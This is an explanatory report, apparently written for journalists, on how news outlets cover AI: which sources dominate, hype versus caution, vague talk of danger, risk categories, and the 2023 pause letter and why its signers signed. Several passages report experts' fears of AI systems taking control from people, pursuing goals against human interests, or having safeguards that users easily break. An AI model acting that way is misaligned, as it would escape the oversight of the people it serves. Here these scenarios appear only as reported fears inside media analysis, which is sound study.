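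The researchers took the 150 most cited AI academics in the UK and the 150 most cited in the US, and counted how often each name appeared in 34 UK and 80 US news outlets between September 1980 and September 2019. Ten people received 76.9% of the mentions in the UK group, and ten received 70% in the US group. More than half of the academics (92 in the UK and 84 in the US) had no mentions.

Scholarly standing did not explain which academics became well known. The ten most cited academics in the UK received 7.5% of the mentions, the ten most cited in the US received 3.6%, and a statistical model showed no relation between citations and mentions. The strongest predictor of mentions was a tie to industry. About 16% of the academics had one, and they received 64.8% of all mentions but only 18.3% of the citations.

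The researchers warn that the cause may run the other way, because technology companies were hiring academics who were already famous. Not every mention is a quotation. The sample also consists of highly cited academics, so the findings don't cover campaigners, lawyers or workers. But they do show how easily the opinions of ten academics can pass for what "AI experts" think when those ten receive most of the attention.

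### Industry-led coverage before ChatGPT

The best-known evidence on sources in AI coverage is *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), a study by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen of 760 UK articles published over eight months. *Making Robots Public* (Wolfson College, 2019) lists the six outlets studied as the Telegraph, the Daily Mail and its website, the Guardian, HuffPost, the BBC and the UK edition of Wired.

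An industry product, announcement or initiative prompted nearly 60% of the articles. Industry supplied 33% of the unique sources, almost twice as many as universities and six times as many as government. Right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning outlets stressed ethics, including discrimination and privacy.

The Reuters Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, changes the finding slightly by saying that a third of *articles* were based on industry sources. That would be a different result, because an article can quote a chief executive alongside four of his critics. The release also reports that 12% of the articles referred to Elon Musk. Musk was selling cars that use AI while warning that AI might destroy civilisation, so the number of articles mentioning him cannot show whether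 the coverage was enthusiastic or alarmed.

Later research has mostly reached similar conclusions. Nielsen, who also co-wrote the 2018 study, summarizes it in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He reports that Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors reviewed 30 published studies of AI coverage and found a strong increase in volume and "largely positive evaluations and economic framing", with some exceptions. Canadian researchers, he adds, found "very few critical voices" in their country's established media, which treated AI more as business news than as science. He concludes that coverage tends to follow industry sources and often reports their claims uncritically, but acknowledges that most of this research predates the boom in coverage of generative AI.

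### Who gets to interpret AI

Counting sources shows who appears in an article, but not whose interpretation readers receive. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) recorded who offered each interpretation of AI in articles from one quality newspaper and one tabloid in each of the US, the UK, Germany and Switzerland. From 14 November 2020 to 17 November 2022, these newspapers published 2,594 articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, and 1,588 of them interpreted it in some way.

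Journalists provided 62.6% of the interpretations. Business figures provided 13.4%, scientists 11.5%, experts from outside science 6.3% and politicians 3.2%. Citizens and interest groups had marginal shares. Among the interpretations that did not come from journalists, business figures provided about 36% and scientists about 31%, so business did not dominate as clearly as the researchers had expected.

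Reporters who write in their own voice that "experts fear AI" interpret the debate, and merge its separate positions, without quoting anyone. If that sentence is in the first paragraph, a critic's quote in the ninth does little to correct it.

Zai and colleagues sorted the interpretations into six frames. The most common, at 35.5%, was progress, which covers AI's everyday usefulness and its concrete dangers. The least common was ethics and morality. Speakers mostly stayed within their own subject:

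- Politicians tended to appear alongside questions of regulation and responsibility.
- Business figures tended to appear alongside economic consequences.
- Scientists tended to appear alongside technical uncertainty, and also alongside the most extreme hopes and fears.

Asking people about what they know is sensible, but it can leave positions out of the coverage. If reporters ask business people about the economy and philosophers about ethics, they may never learn that a philosopher thinks the economic forecasts are wrong. The researchers grouped citizens, interest groups and non-scientific experts as civil society, and found that they were the most critical speakers. Leaving them out would make the debate look more favourable to AI than it is.

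The researchers then repeated the analysis with software that looked for named people and organisations that were the grammatical subject of a sentence. In both analyses, progress was the most common frame and ethics the least common, and business and scientists had high standing. The results differed sharply for politicians, who had 32.8% of the voices in the software analysis, while journalists had only 14.6%.

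The gap arises because a politician can be the subject of a sentence without saying anything, as in "The president visited a laboratory", while the reporter who wrote the sentence is hardly ever named in it. The paper reports a test that found no significant difference between the two sets of shares, but the test statistic (56.2 with seven degrees of freedom) would mean a highly significant difference, not the stated p-value of 0.22. The hand-coded figures are the better guide to who speaks.

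### The French press

The same weakness affects the findings on France. One team analysed 13,795 articles that nine national newspapers published between January 2012 and June 2022, using software to find names that often appeared together. In the articles from 2016 to 2019, four large groups of names stood out: the big technology companies, French and European politicians, carmakers, and defence, aerospace and security firms. The only notable exception was a small group of the left-wing newspaper L'Humanité, the trade union CGT, the Communist Party and the national ethics committee.

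The team concluded that industry and government monopolised the discussion. Its method shows that journalists wrote a great deal about companies and ministers, but not how often journalists quoted them. The subjects of the articles still lend the conclusion some support. Government announcements, conferences and public support for start-ups made up 22.55% of the material from those years, and the international economics of AI and the activities of American and Chinese technology companies made up another 18%.

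Other voices became more prominent when there was a particular system to object to. When the city of Nice tested facial recognition at its carnival in 2019, Libération quoted opposition councillors who worried about data protection and civil liberties. They would have had little reason to appear in an article about the future of AI. From 2020 the newspapers also diverged politically. L'Humanité, Libération, Le Monde and La Croix used similar vocabulary about facial recognition, freedoms and regulation, while Les Échos, Le Figaro and La Tribune wrote more about economics and innovation.

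Social media had a wider range of speakers than the newspapers, but the added speakers were not only the critics whom the newspapers had left out. The team also studied about 3.6 million posts on X and 63,213 on Facebook. On X, between 2020 and 2022, a cluster of far-right users and accounts spreading misinformation and conspiracy theories made up 4.36% of users, compared with 1.71% for technology critics and left-leaning users. Conspiracy theories made up 9.38% of the Facebook discussion in that period.

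### When developers speak alone

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied how sources relate to tone in 208 articles with AI as a central topic, published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded whom each article cited and whether it mainly stressed AI's benefits or its costs.

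The researchers considered whether sources had a stake in the product under discussion. University researchers describing their own system counted as having a stake, since they may be hoping for funding and are usually attached to their work.

| Sources in the article | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71.2% | 21.2% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46.1% | 32.2% |
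| Only others, or no sources | 41 | 12.2% | 70.7% |

The pattern is strong, but it does not prove that sources cause the tone. A reporter covering a product launch will call the product's developers, and one investigating a harmful system will call the people it harmed, so the subject may determine both the tone and the sources.

Reporters can also be critical without quoting a critic. Of the New York Times articles that cited only invested people, 38% still stressed costs, because the journalists gave their own negative opinions. The figure at The Wall Street Journal was 7%. These percentages come from a few dozen articles at most, but they fit Zai and colleagues' finding that journalists do most of the interpreting themselves.

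Vicsek and colleagues found that 62.9% of the 35 articles citing a politician or government source mainly stressed costs, whereas Zai and colleagues found politicians among the most euphoric speakers. The studies covered different countries and used different units of analysis. Vicsek and colleagues judged the whole article, so a story about fraud could count as negative even if it quoted a senator praising AI. Zai and colleagues judged what the speaker said.

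Activists were the rarest sources, appearing in only eight of the 208 articles, while company sources appeared in 155. Seven of the eight articles with activists mainly stressed costs.

### Hype or caution

Nielsen writes that computer scientists often complain in private that journalists are relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots", but reads the research as showing that coverage is mostly uncritical. Vicsek and colleagues describe the coverage they studied as cautious. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) find that caution is especially typical of North American news. These findings can all be true because the studies measured different things.

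| Study | Coverage | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six UK outlets over eight months, published in 2018 | The occasion for each article and its sources | Nearly 60% of articles followed industry news |
| Zai and colleagues | Eight newspapers in four countries, November 2020 to November 2022 | Whether each interpretation favoured AI | On progress and economics, mostly favourable by hand and mostly unfavourable by software |
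| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US newspapers, July 2021 to June 2022 | Benefits against costs, and exaggerated language | 46% mainly benefits, 37% mainly costs, little exaggeration |
| Piper and Pearman | 12 English-language outlets in four regions, January 2022 to September 2024 | Tone, and the moral a reader might draw | North American coverage more negative and more cautionary than elsewhere |

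Much of the conflict is about the word "hype". Vicsek and colleagues use it for grandiose promises combined with rising coverage. They found few such promises, and more often found disappointment that AI had fallen short. But more articles stressed benefits than costs, which is close to the "largely positive" coverage in the Brause review. An article could follow a company's announcement, quote its chief executive and describe a useful product without claiming it will change the world. The 2018 study would count that article as industry-led, while Vicsek and colleagues would count it as free of hype.

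Coverage also varies by outlet. In the same year and by the same measure, 58% of The Wall Street Journal's articles mainly stressed benefits, compared with 29% of The Washington Post's.

The tone of coverage also varies by region. Piper and Pearman used language models to extract the tone and implied moral of 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East. Their statistical model predicts that 33.1% of the North American articles are negative, compared with 12.8 to 14.7% in the other regions. But it predicts a higher share, 40.8%, among North American articles that only mentioned AI or matched the search by accident. So the North American outlets' coverage was negative in general, and somewhat less negative when AI was the subject.

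After the researchers adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions fell from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. This drop probably overstates how much of the caution is just habit. Teaching caution is likely to make a story's tone negative, so adjusting for tone may remove some of the concern about AI that the researchers wanted to measure.

The effect of the period is harder to assess. Vicsek and colleagues studied a quiet year between the peak of 2019 and the surge after ChatGPT. They note that some later studies found more emphasis on risk, while a preprint found that positive coverage still dominated. They also note that most analyses of the later period used only headlines or parts of articles. None of the four studies in the table includes anything published after September 2024, so they cannot show how newspapers reported the industry's own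 warnings in 2026.

Those warnings also show why tone is a poor measure of how diverse the sources are. Zahn's September report for ABC would probably count as cautious, yet its most prominent sources came from the companies building the technology. Coverage can shift from hype to caution while still relying on the same few people to explain what AI means.

### Four ways to choose sources

**Quoting one source from each side** is quick and shows readers at once that people disagree. Like two-camp labels, it works best for yes-or-no decisions. But reporters in a hurry tend to pick the clearest speakers, who are often the most extreme. Two sources who disagree can also share an interest. If Altman and Amodei differ over regulation, readers hear two views on how AI companies should behave, both from people who run one. A source with no stake in the product would add more than a second executive.

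**The most prominent person** is often a legitimate choice because prominence can come with power. Altman's opinion of a pause is news because his company would have to carry it out. In the 2019 study, mentions had no measurable relation to academic citations, which is a reason not to treat prominence as evidence of knowledge. Reporters can quote Altman on what OpenAI intends to do and ask someone else whether it will work. Quoting a prominent source can also merge separate positions by accident, as when one worried Nobel laureate comes to represent every worried scientist.

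When a claim can be checked, the best source is usually the person with the most expertise on that specific claim. A specialist in monitoring data centres could assess Hodak's objection to a training ban better than Bengio or Hinton, though few readers would recognise the specialist's name. Finding such a person takes time, and a general reporter may struggle to judge who is an expert. Citation counts measure influence on other academics, not whether someone is right about enforcement.

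Choosing sources by their expertise works less well for claims about the distant future. A pioneer of machine learning knows how the systems learn, but nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. The people who know most about the newest models may work for the developers. Former employees can help, though their knowledge goes out of date and some leave after a dispute. Vicsek and colleagues found that 32 of the articles they studied cited at least one former employee.

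**A spread across positions** does the most to keep separate positions from being merged, and Vicsek and colleagues recommend more varied sources, including civil society, policymakers and critical scholars. Its main drawback is that it takes up space. It can also create false balance, because readers may assume that five people quoted for five opinions represent equally large groups. The French posts on X and Facebook show that range doesn't guarantee quality, so an editor still has to judge which positions have serious arguments behind them.

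For a short item on Hendrycks's proposal, a reporter could combine these methods by quoting Hendrycks, asking a monitoring specialist whether the pause is enforceable, and adding one sentence on who rejects the proposal for other reasons. It also helps to ask each source where they disagree with people on their own side, because the answer may be the most informative thing they say.

An outlet doesn't have to fit every position into one article. One UK outlet in the 2019 study had begun to record the gender of its sources because its journalists kept going back to the same people. Such a record could also include what each source thinks is likely to go wrong and what they want done about it. After a month, an editor could see whether, for example, 40 people quoted by the outlet's reporters all held the same opinion.

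## Saying which dangers are meant

An article can quote people who hold five different positions and still merge them if the reporter sums up their fears as "AI risks". A fraud investigator, a trade unionist and a researcher who expects machines to take control from people would all agree that AI is risky. Readers told only this have to guess which danger each person means, and may assume that all three mean the same one.

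Readers can usually tell fears apart if a report states how the harm would happen, whom it would hurt and when. How it would happen includes who would build, sell or misuse the system. "Criminals are cloning people's voices to trick their relatives out of money" gives all three details, while "AI threatens society" gives none.

Long articles can also leave it unclear which dangers people mean. Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, examined a 2023 Daily Mail article of about 2,000 words whose headline raised the possibility of AI destroying humanity. The article also covered job losses, education, privacy, weapons of mass destruction and ChatGPT's alleged left-wing bias. It mentioned Musk, Altman and Bill Gates, and a reader could easily conclude that all three fear everything on the list.

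### Vague warnings after ChatGPT

The clearest measure of vague talk about AI's dangers comes from *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024). Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They then picked out the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI.

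Software labelled the semantic frames in each sentence. In linguistics, a semantic frame is a type of situation with set roles, which is much narrower than a news frame. For example, the word "warning" in a sentence about artists who warn against AI-generated images signals *Warning*, with the artists as speaker and the images as topic. The researchers chose 19 frames related to danger, including *Warning*, *Theft* and *Weapon*, and counted the articles with at least one of them in a sentence about AI.

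The share of articles with danger language rose from 37.7% before the release to 44.8% after it. Their number grew much faster, from about 50 a month to about 380, because the sites were also publishing more than six times as many articles about AI.

A sentence can contain a danger frame without presenting AI as the danger, as when it describes software that catches thieves. Two of the researchers therefore sorted 200 danger sentences from each period by hand. The table gives each researcher's counts.

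| Sentences in which AI is a source of danger | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified or broad danger | 26 and 32 | 56 and 61 |
| Danger to humanity, including extinction | 23 and 21 | 33 and 35 |
| Crime and cheating | 9 and 4 | 17 and 16 |
| Jobs | 6 and 5 | 11 and 16 |
| Specific reported cases | 6 and 0 | 11 and 7 |
| Total | 70 and 62 | 128 and 135 |

Unspecified danger was the largest group in both periods and roughly doubled. The software's labels also suggest that it grew. The frame *Being_at_risk*, unlike *Risky_situation*, requires a sentence to state who or what is in danger. After the release, the share of *Being_at_risk* rose by 39% and the share of *Risky_situation* by 87%.

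Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the growth in danger talk largely to particular uses of AI, such as fraud, and then to vague threats. Their counts suggest that vague threats contributed more. Of the 58 extra danger sentences that one reader found, 30 were about unspecified dangers and 8 were about crime and cheating. Of the other reader's 73, 29 were about unspecified dangers and 12 were about crime and cheating.

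It is less clear whether warnings about AI became vaguer on average. Among sentences that presented AI as a source of danger, the share that didn't specify the danger rose from 37% to 44% by one reader's count and fell from 52% to 45% by the other's. News readers saw many more vague warnings mainly because they saw many more warnings overall.

The method probably exaggerates how vague whole articles were. A reporter might write "Critics point to the risks of AI" and list those risks in the next sentence, but the researchers would have missed the list if that sentence did not mention AI by name. The word "AI" was also becoming less precise. The researchers call it a "floating signifier", a term to which people keep attaching new meanings. By mid-2023 "the risks of AI" could mean the risks of an image generator, a chatbot or a future superintelligence, so a reporter often needs to specify the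 system as well as the harm.

### Which dangers news outlets report

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, counted the dangers that reporters specified. They used GDELT, a database of online news, to find English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024. After filtering out corporate blogs and losing most of the rest to paywalls and dead links, they were left with 42,853 articles from 27 countries.

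They then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI and summarise every negative effect in them. This produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand, starting from an existing list of risks and adding 16 categories. GPT-4o sorted the rest.

| Category | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
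|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election misinformation, unstable financial markets, damage to journalism | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright infringement | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, damage to mental health, loss of human creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual harassment, information on building weapons | 8.3% |
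| Existential | The end of humanity, loss of control leading to war, systems that work against human interests | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Carbon emissions, water use, mining | 1.9% |

An article could count in several categories. Societal risks were the most common category in all six regions, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risk was most common in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and least common in Africa.

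The ranking covers only six of the twelve categories. GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders was mediocre, averaging 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the researchers reported only the categories in which it had found at least 70% of the cases the humans found. They dropped "structure and power", the most natural category for LeCun's fear that a few companies will control AI, so the table can't show whether newspapers reported that fear more or less often than extinction.

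Even the six categories group together people who fear different things. "Societal" includes a call-centre worker's fear of losing her job and an economist's fear that AI will invent financial products no human understands. Someone who worries that a chatbot will help a terrorist build a biological weapon belongs under "content safety", alongside people who campaign against sexual images of children. If that weapon could kill most of humanity, the worry could just as reasonably go under "existential".

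### How extinction can fill the headlines and stay a small share

The 7.2% figure is consistent with what people who followed the news in 2023 remember, though many of them would find it surprisingly low. The study covers 34 months, so a subject that dominates one month will largely disappear in the average. If an outlet published 100 critical articles about AI every month over those 34 months, and 60 of them mentioned extinction in one month and five in every other month, extinction would appear in 6.6% of the total.

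Extinction coverage comes in bursts. Horváthová searched British newspapers for articles on existential risk in the six months after ChatGPT's release and kept 196. The number peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction. She had already found in a trial search that one event can dominate headlines for several months.

Headlines also differ from the articles beneath them. Most of the 196 articles mentioned existential risk only in passing, and few made it their main subject. Horváthová read five of them closely and found that they tended to quote an influential person on the danger, then move on without much explanation of how it might happen. A Scottish newspaper briefly mentioned an "existential threat", then turned to disinformation and what AI could do for Scotland's life sciences industry.

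An article count gives one line about extinction in a story on chatbots the same weight as a front-page story about it, so 7.2% could overstate the space that outlets gave the subject and still understate how many people noticed it. Allaham and colleagues calculated that percentage only from articles that reported some negative effect of AI. Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 articles, which is under 3% of all the articles they collected.

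Percentages for smaller groups can be almost meaningless. In Australia and its neighbours, 23.1% of articles from outlets the researchers rated as right-wing mentioned existential risk, the highest figure for any group. But the sample had very few such articles, and 23.1% could be just three out of thirteen.

The data end in October 2024, so they can't show how much news coverage was about extinction in the autumn of 2026, when Amodei, Irving and Hendrycks were all making headlines. Counting such headlines wouldn't show whether they make readers forget present harms.

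### Outlets that share a word but not a worry

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same team, covers six of the countries over the same period: the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The researchers again used GPT-4o to summarise negative effects, this time from 12,385 articles. They then used it to sort the summaries into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o did much better at this task, with an average score of 0.90 on 300 summaries they had sorted by hand.

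Changing the categories changed the ranking. The 27-country study grouped economic and political harms under "societal", which ranked first in every country. The MIT list separates "socioeconomic and environmental harms" from "malicious actors and misuse", which includes disinformation campaigns. With these categories, socioeconomic and environmental harms led in South Africa (44.6% of articles) and the United States (37.3%), while misuse led in the other four countries and had its highest share in Australia (38.6%).

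The MIT list has no separate category for extinction. Its category "AI system safety, failures and limitations" covers both the danger that an AI system will pursue its own goals and the danger that a system won't work properly. About 20% of the American articles fell into this category. An editor who took that figure as the share of coverage about rogue AI would also be counting stories about unreliable chatbots.

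The researchers also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check for 7,893 articles from 69 outlets. The differences were clearest between outlets rated right and outlets rated left:

| Risk category | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 43.1% | 36.2% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 36.1% | 24.9% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 25.7% | 36.7% |
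| Misinformation | 20.8% | 21.6% |

Right-wing and left-wing outlets often meant different victims when they reported on discrimination. The percentages alone don't show this difference, and might make right-wing outlets seem more worried about discrimination than left-wing ones. Right-wing outlets reported that Google's Gemini had drawn the American founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT might give answers skewed against conservatives. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on police who wrongly arrested a pregnant woman after a facial recognition match.

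The pattern was similar for misuse. People on the right often feared a government that wanted to "make AI woke" or remove conservative ideas from the internet, while people on the left often feared someone using AI to spread far-right conspiracy theories or false claims of voter fraud. A report that "both left and right fear the misuse of AI" would be accurate but would omit that each side often feared misuse by the other.

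The outlets also covered safety failures differently, though without the political language. Left-wing outlets wrote more about unreliable systems and safeguards that users could easily break, while right-wing outlets wrote more about catastrophe for humanity. That fits the 27-country study, in which right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of articles and left-wing outlets in 6.8%.

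These comparisons are better evidence that the difference exists than of how large it is. Right-rated outlets supplied fewer than 500 articles, and paywalled newspapers are largely missing. The researchers chose the examples of political wording and did not count how often it appeared. Because they worked from GPT-4o's summaries rather than the reporters' sentences, some of the wording they quote may be GPT-4o's.

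### Comparisons with nuclear weapons and climate change

Reporters often use a familiar danger to explain an unfamiliar one. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change were common in all three.

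The two researchers call this kind of coverage a "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over AI and journalists take part in the story as well as telling it. They found less simple hype than critics of the press often claim. The coverage repeatedly assumed that AI's impact is unavoidable, though nobody knows what form it will take. Magalhães thinks this assumption serves the interests of large technology companies, and that newspapers should have given more room to people who call for radical resistance to how companies are developing AI.

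Readers who see AI compared to nuclear weapons learn that the danger is large, but not how the two are alike. One person may mean that AI could kill millions of people, another that rival states are racing to build it, and a third that only a treaty could control it. Hendrycks and someone who wants America to win the race against China could both make this comparison and draw opposite conclusions.

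The comparison can also change the claim. Horváthová notes that in May 2023 The Independent reported the extinction statement under the headline "AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn". The signatories had asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they had not said that the risks were equal. A reporter can keep the comparison and avoid this mistake by adding what the two dangers have in common, for example "which they believe also needs international control".

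Words that treat AI as an independent force have a similar effect, because they make it hard to see which company built a system or who decided to use it. Horváthová points to the Daily Mail's phrase that AI is "already making a sinister impression on the world". If a lender's software rejects applicants unfairly, readers can tell whom to hold responsible from "the bank used software that rejected more Black applicants", but not from "AI discriminates against borrowers".

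Horváthová's judgements need some care, because she says that her politics are left-wing and that she came to the project opposed to talk of distant catastrophe. Her definition of existential risk also includes discussion of autonomous weapons, which many people fear for reasons unrelated to extinction. But her observation that newspapers rarely explain how AI might end humanity does not depend on whether the danger is real, and people who believe in the danger have at least as much reason to want it explained.

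### Why reporters leave out the explanation

Coverage from 2025 suggests that news articles also leave AI risks other than extinction unexplained. For her master's thesis at Victoria University of Wellington, *To Know Enough to Ask the Questions*, Hannah Betts studied 246 New Zealand news articles and then interviewed eight journalists about their work. She found that 42.6% of references to AI risks neither defined nor explained the risk, 28.7% defined it without saying how or why it arises, and 28.7% explained the mechanism.

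The first figure is very similar to the share of unspecified dangers that Ryazanov and colleagues found after ChatGPT's release, but the two studies measured different things. If an article mentioned "job losses" and said no more about them, Betts would count the risk as unexplained, while Ryazanov and colleagues would count it as a specific danger. Leaving a risk unexplained is not always a failure, since most readers know what losing a job means. Far fewer know what "misalignment" means (an AI system pursuing goals that conflict with what people want).

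Journalists gave Betts three main reasons for the way they write about risks.

The first was simplicity. The journalists try to condense technical material and keep to the big picture, and they explain a mechanism only when the story depends on it. This would account for much of what Horváthová saw in Britain, where existential risk was usually a side issue. A reporter writing about Scottish industry has little reason to spend three sentences on how a machine might escape human control, but she could leave out the phrase "existential threat."

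Access to information was another reason. The journalists found academics helpful, and some relied on them to point out important risks. New Zealand law does not require companies to disclose how their systems perform, and reporters had to make formal requests for government data. Most interviewees said they distrusted sources outside universities. One nevertheless published a company's claim that its model was 92% accurate, and told Betts he or she "had no reason not to believe them".

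The third reason was how much the journalists knew about AI. They were generalists who felt they needed to know only enough to ask good questions. But those who knew more about AI recognised more risks and raised issues their sources had not mentioned. Betts notes that climate reporters can rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for a summary of what scientists agree on, whereas AI reporters have no equally established reference. The closest equivalent is the International AI Safety Report, which covers only general-purpose AI. None of the eight mentioned it.

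These gaps affect which dangers get reported. New Zealand news media rarely mentioned bias, misalignment and AI-assisted cyberattacks compared with the attention these risks get from academics or the public, according to Glean Report's *A snapshot of New Zealand news media reporting on AI*, a notice for a seminar that Betts gave. Even a carefully written article will leave out a risk that neither the reporter nor the source thought of.

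### Rewriting a vague sentence

"Experts warn of AI dangers" is five words long and would be true on almost any day. A reporter could replace it with three people's claims, using remarks described earlier:

Paul Christiano of the OpenAI Foundation puts the chance of AI taking control at 50% and thinks an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most of his listeners. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute warns about using AI in nuclear operations. Natalie Foster of the Economic Security Project fears that workers will end up in new jobs without social protection.

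The new version is about 60 words longer. Nobody could now mistake Foster for someone who is predicting a machine takeover, or suppose that a rule on nuclear operations would satisfy Christiano. Checking each claim for a mechanism, victims and a time scale also shows what the reporter still has to find out:

| Person | What could go wrong | Who would suffer | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI systems take control from people | Most people in his audience, and presumably many others | Within their lifetimes |
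| Khlaaf | Something fails when people use AI in nuclear operations | The sentence doesn't say | The sentence doesn't say |
| Foster | New jobs come without social protection | Workers | The sentence doesn't say |

Reporters could ask Khlaaf whether she means power stations or weapons, and whether anyone already uses AI in the way she fears. They could ask Foster whether she is describing this year's workers or those of 2035.

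Some people who warn of a danger can't say how it would happen. Yudkowsky has long argued that nobody can predict how a much more intelligent system would defeat humanity, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves will beat them. Sceptics see this as a way to avoid giving evidence. A reporter does not have to settle the argument, but "he expects AI to kill everyone and says that nobody can know how" is more informative than "he warns of AI dangers" or an invented scenario with killer robots.

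A writer without room for three sentences can still show that the fears differ, as in "Experts' fears about AI range from a machine takeover to insecure work." Readers may think every expert fears both, so this sentence works best if the writer later specifies who fears which. In a headline, it is usually simplest to name one danger and one person. "Christiano: 50% chance AI takes control" is about as short as "Experts warn of AI dangers", and readers who disagree with it will know which claim they are rejecting.

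## Reporting open letters and joint statements

Organisers of open letters often keep the wording broad so that people with different fears and plans can sign. This makes a joint letter the easiest place in the debate for reporters to merge separate positions, because the signers did agree on something and their names appear together.

A signature on an open letter or joint statement shows that someone was willing to put their name to the text, but not why, or how much of it they believe. A headline has room for only one phrase, so it usually presents the text as a belief or demand that every signer shares, and adds the number of signers and the most famous names.

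### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree to it quickly. It later added that this did not mean a pause on AI development in general.

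People could sign the letter for many reasons. It asks whether machines should flood the world with propaganda, automate all the jobs, replace humans or take control of civilisation. It also proposes watermarks for AI-generated content, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Nate Soares of MIRI signed, and so did Gary Marcus, who doubts that current methods will lead to AGI. Craig Peters, chief executive of Getty Images, and Emad Mostaque, chief executive of Stability AI, signed although Getty was suing Stability over its use of Getty's photographs.

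Three headlines from that week could almost be about three different letters:

- Fortune (2023) reported a call for a six-month "ban" on creating powerful AI. Its photo caption called the same request a pause, and its first sentence called it a moratorium.
- Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, from the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, has the signers "pleading for safer AI systems" and leaves the request for the first paragraph.
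- Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, headed their criticism "A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks".

"Ban" suggests a law, though the letter first asked companies to stop voluntarily. "Sci-fi" fits the passage about losing control of civilisation but not the passages about propaganda and jobs.

The organisers soon tried to correct the reporting. On 31 March they wrote, in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that the request did not imply "a pause or ban on all AI research and development". They added that their answers did not necessarily reflect the signers' views. Reporters should heed that warning, because even a letter's writers can't say what its signers meant by signing.

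### Why people signed the pause letter

The best evidence on the signers' reasons comes from *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), by two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They emailed the first hundred signers with public email addresses and nearly all the early signers from MIT, 143 people in total. They received 37 contributions over about three weeks and interviewed 21 of the signers.

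Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not share the apocalyptic fears in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

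People signed the letter to get the attention of different groups. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought it "gives some cover to companies for being cautious", since a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, hoped to get regulators' attention, because "a thousand signatures won't make a difference". Others wanted the public to start discussing AI.

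The signers also had different concerns. Most mentioned job losses, though they disagreed about how bad these would be. Vardi expected more convincing phishing emails, Reiner worried that a few companies were becoming more powerful than most small countries, and Winfield was angry about how companies treat the poorly paid workers who moderate online content. Only a few shared the letter's focus on existential risk.

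Two men whose names are on a letter asking OpenAI to stop training larger models also disagreed about remedies. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought no system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop, and that even a 1% chance of AI eradicating humankind would be reason enough to stop. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a British research firm, did not "want OpenAI (or any other company) to stop doing what it's doing". He wanted regulators to be able to inspect training data.

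But all the signers the students heard from thought that unrestrained speed was wrong for AI, and none would leave the technology entirely to the free market. A fair summary would have said that signers wanted AI companies to be more careful and governments to regulate them, not that they feared extinction.

The study is a course paper without peer review. About three-quarters of the people the students emailed did not contribute, and those who did may have had more reservations than the others. The students seldom say how many people held a view, so readers can't check words like "several". Most of the conversations took place in April and May, after weeks of public criticism of the letter, when some signers may have wanted to distance themselves from it. But the interviewees approved how the students represented them, so the quotations are probably reliable.

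The sample also covers only early signers, many of whom the institute had approached personally, and nobody has asked the other signers why they signed. The students put the total number of signers at more than 50,000, while the institute's 5 May copy of the letter shows 27,565.

### One sentence about extinction

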